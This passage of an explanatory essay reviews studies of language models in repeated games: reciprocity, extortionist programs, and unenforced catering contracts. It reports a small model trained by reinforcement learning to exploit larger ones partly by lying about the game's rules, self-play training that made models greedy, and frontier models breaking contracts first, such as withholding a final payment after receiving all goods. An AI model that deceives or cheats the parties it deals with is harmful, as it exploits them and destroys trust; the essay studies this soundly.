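The columns below show differences in percentage points. The first compares ordinary agents in a society with two instructed members to ordinary agents in a society with none. The second compares instructed agents in that mixed society to agents in a society where everyone had the instructions. The last, from separate matches against programs, shows how much lower the model's cooperation rate was after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation.

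| Model | Ordinary agents, with two instructed agents present | Instructed agents, with ordinary agents present | Fall after a betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +14.2 | −3.5 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +11.8 | −19.0 | 47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | +0.9 | −12.1 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −8.9 | −23.5 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −11.5 | −5.7 | −28 |

Instructed agents made ordinary Qwen and DeepSeek agents more cooperative but made ordinary Gemma and Llama agents less cooperative. In all five models, instructed agents cooperated less when grouped with ordinary agents. Their instructions allowed brief retaliation, so they did not necessarily ignore them.

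Jung and colleagues attribute the split to the difference between reasoning models (the first three) and ordinary instruction-tuned ones, but Olmo is a reasoning model and hardly changed. The last column suggests that the split may instead depend on whether a model bases its moves on its partner's. A model that does so will react to betrayal and also respond well to cooperative partners, and the two models that reacted most strongly to betrayal also responded best to cooperation. Llama did not respond well to cooperative partners, and it cooperated more after being betrayed than after mutual cooperation. With five models, this evidence is only suggestive.

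### An opponent that takes most of the gains

The programs in those separate matches included two extortionists. The stronger one defects in the first round and always defects after its opponent defects. After its opponent cooperates, it cooperates 69% of the time if it also cooperated in that round, and 54% of the time if it defected.

In a long match, this extortionist program cooperates about 64% of the time with a player that forgives every betrayal. The player earns about 1.9 points a round and the program earns 3.7. If the player always defects, both earn 1 point a round. A selfish player can therefore nearly double its score by forgiving, even though the program takes most of the gains.

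Jung and colleagues describe the instruction-tuned models' cooperation with extortionists as passive compliance that leaves the models open to exploitation. They are right about the exploitation, but the reasoning models mostly ended up near mutual defection, which was worse for both sides. Refusing to cooperate with an extortionist makes sense if it might switch to a fairer strategy in response, but these extortionists were fixed programs.

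Some of the reasoning models' defection was also short-sighted. In its written reasoning, Qwen often calculated the expected payoff of a single round and defected because that earned more. When Jung and colleagues reminded it that the best move for one round may not give the highest total payoff, the gap between Qwen's cooperation rates with generous and extortionate programs grew from 53 to 80 percentage points, mainly because it kept cooperating with the generous ones. The reminder had no such effect on Llama.

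### A small model trained to exploit larger ones

An opponent that learns can be more dangerous than a fixed extortionist. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) describes training such an opponent in a game called Trust-and-Split. Two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message and then proposes how many coins to keep. If the proposals total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. Both players then see the hands and the proposals.

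Two honest players who always leave the coins to whoever has the winning hand average 50 points each a round. If both demand all the coins, they get five each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, so they average 27.5.

Piche and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, to maximise its own points against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model. They kept the larger model frozen so that it couldn't adapt. After about 50 training steps, Qwen began to exploit it, and the gap kept widening. Qwen began to exploit GPT-5 Nano after about 150 steps, though this result comes from a single training run. The researchers plot the gains against both models but don't state a final score. Both opponents used low reasoning effort, and a higher setting might have protected them.

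The learner won partly by lying about the rules. For example, when it had scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beats rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted claims like this, and in a published example it reasoned about arithmetic without considering that the other player might be deceiving it. It may not have noticed the betrayal, so accepting the claims probably wasn't forgiveness.

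Training can produce an exploiter even when nobody intends to build one. When Piche and colleagues trained models from several families against copies of themselves, rewarding each copy only for its own points, all the models became greedy.

#### Why the learner couldn't exploit a reciprocator

Piche and colleagues also trained agents with a method called Advantage Alignment. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes a move more likely if the agent did better than average after making it. Let A be this difference, which researchers call the advantage, and let B be the same quantity for the opponent. Advantage Alignment replaces A in round t with

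Aₜ + βγBₜ(γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …),

where β sets the strength of the added term and γ, which is below 1, gives recent rounds more weight. The bracket is positive if the agent has been doing well and negative if it has been doing badly. Training therefore favours moves that help the opponent after good rounds and moves that hurt it after bad ones.

The result resembles tit-for-tat. In one published match, the agent claimed the coins after its opponent acted greedily, then went back to sharing two rounds later, once the opponent had shared again. A new learner trained against frozen agents of this kind ended up cooperating, because greed in one round left it with fewer coins in later ones.

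The table shows average points a round in Trust-and-Split against greedy opponents that Piche and colleagues had trained separately.

| Player | Own points | Greedy opponent's points |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to maximise both players' total | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Trained with Advantage Alignment | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Also greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |

Against a greedy opponent, the unconditional cooperator earns 10 points a round less than it would by being greedy too. The reciprocator gives up only about 1 point, and it earns 41.6 when paired with another reciprocator. But it doesn't treat unconditional cooperators entirely fairly, earning 44.9 points to their 37.1.

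The method isn't fully reliable either, since two of the eight training runs in Trust-and-Split produced greedy agents. A learner can neither exploit these agents nor build cooperation with them. Telling an untrained Qwen to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the two games about dividing items, where it's harder to say what counts as a defection.

### Breaking contracts

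*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested three stronger models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, in a setting closer to business. A customer pays a caterer in six separate weeks, and the caterer delivers in the five weeks between payments. Nothing enforces their contract. Each model played both roles under 180 contracts, with instructions to maximise its own utility.

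One of the models' opponents was a program that never paid or delivered. The table shows how often the models broke the contract at least once after the program broke it, and the share of later turns in which they still complied.

| Model and role | Retaliated (share of games) | Kept complying (share of turns) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, customer | 89.5% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, customer | 99.2% | 0.8% |
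| GPT-5.6 Sol, customer | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, supplier | 100% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, supplier | 100% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, supplier | 100% | 0% |

Unlike GPT-OSS-120B, these models rarely let an opponent keep exploiting them. But the experiments also differed in other ways. An unpaid bill is easier to spot than a lie about rock, paper, scissors, and these models used high reasoning effort. Forgiving this program also couldn't achieve anything, because it never paid as a customer. Claude lost an average of 19.6 as a supplier by delivering to it, and Gemini lost 11.4.

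The models were much less trustworthy themselves. Another program, much like grim trigger, kept to the contract until the other side broke it, then stopped dealing for good. The models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of their games with it, depending on the model and the role. GPT-5.6 Sol was the worst offender as a customer. It typically withheld the final payment after receiving all the goods, and it averaged 366, compared with 344 for a customer that kept to the contract. In one game, Claude stopped delivering once the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients.

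These are the moves of a payoff optimiser, which defects when the other side can no longer punish it. Much like an optimiser, the models also broke contracts far less often when Sajja and colleagues told them that they would deal with the same party again. Direct instructions not to defect first also lowered the rate, to between 2.8% and 13.1%. Since the original instructions asked for maximum utility, these results show that the models can optimise when told to, but not that they would do so without a goal.

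The games most relevant to forgiveness were those in which the cooperative supplier fell short first. This happened in 2.8% of its games with a cooperative customer, or about 5 in 180, presumably because ingredients had spoiled or gone missing. All three models retaliated every time it happened to them and never complied again. The customer sees only what arrives, so it can't tell whether a shortfall was accidental or deliberate. But a supplier that has tried to deliver is worth forgiving, and by withholding payment the models ended a relationship that could have recovered.

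### How much forgiveness can an agent afford?

Forgiveness can prevent an accidental defection from setting off repeated retaliation, but an agent that always forgives is open to exploitation. For the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, we can calculate how much forgiveness is safe.

Suppose an agent always returns cooperation and forgives a defection with probability f. As with tit-for-tat, a single defection gains an opponent 2 points and costs it 3 in the next round if the agent retaliates, which now happens only with probability 1 − f. If the game continues with probability p, defecting doesn't pay as long as 3p(1 − f) ≥ 2, or

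f ≤ 1 − 2/(3p).

In a very long game, the agent can therefore forgive up to a third of defections. The limit falls to 26% if each round has a 10% chance of being the last, and to 11% if that chance is 25%. It reaches zero when the chance of continuing, p, is 2/3, which is also the threshold for tit-for-tat.

In Payne and Alloui-Cros's showdown tournament, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini both forgave far more than the 26% limit, and Claude still gained a copy. However, none of Claude's opponents had trained against it. A learner like the one Piche and colleagues built might well have discovered that it could score higher by betraying Claude.

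Forgiving at a rate below the limit still helps a lot after an accidental defection. If two such agents are cooperating and one defects by mistake, they take turns retaliating until one of them forgives. In a long game, this takes an average of (1 − f)/f retaliations, where f is the share of defections they forgive. The average is 3 if they forgive a quarter of defections and 9 if they forgive a tenth. Each retaliation lowers the pair's combined score by 1 point.

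This limit doesn't apply to groups, where retaliation can't single out the free rider. In a group, the value of forgiveness depends on whether the remaining cooperators can still succeed. In the collective-risk game at 90% risk, five players who cover for one free rider keep 16 units each, compared with an expected 4 if they all give up. With two free riders, the other four have to give 30 units each, which leaves them better off only if the risk is above 75%. With three, the rest would have to give everything they have, so forgiveness can't leave them better off.
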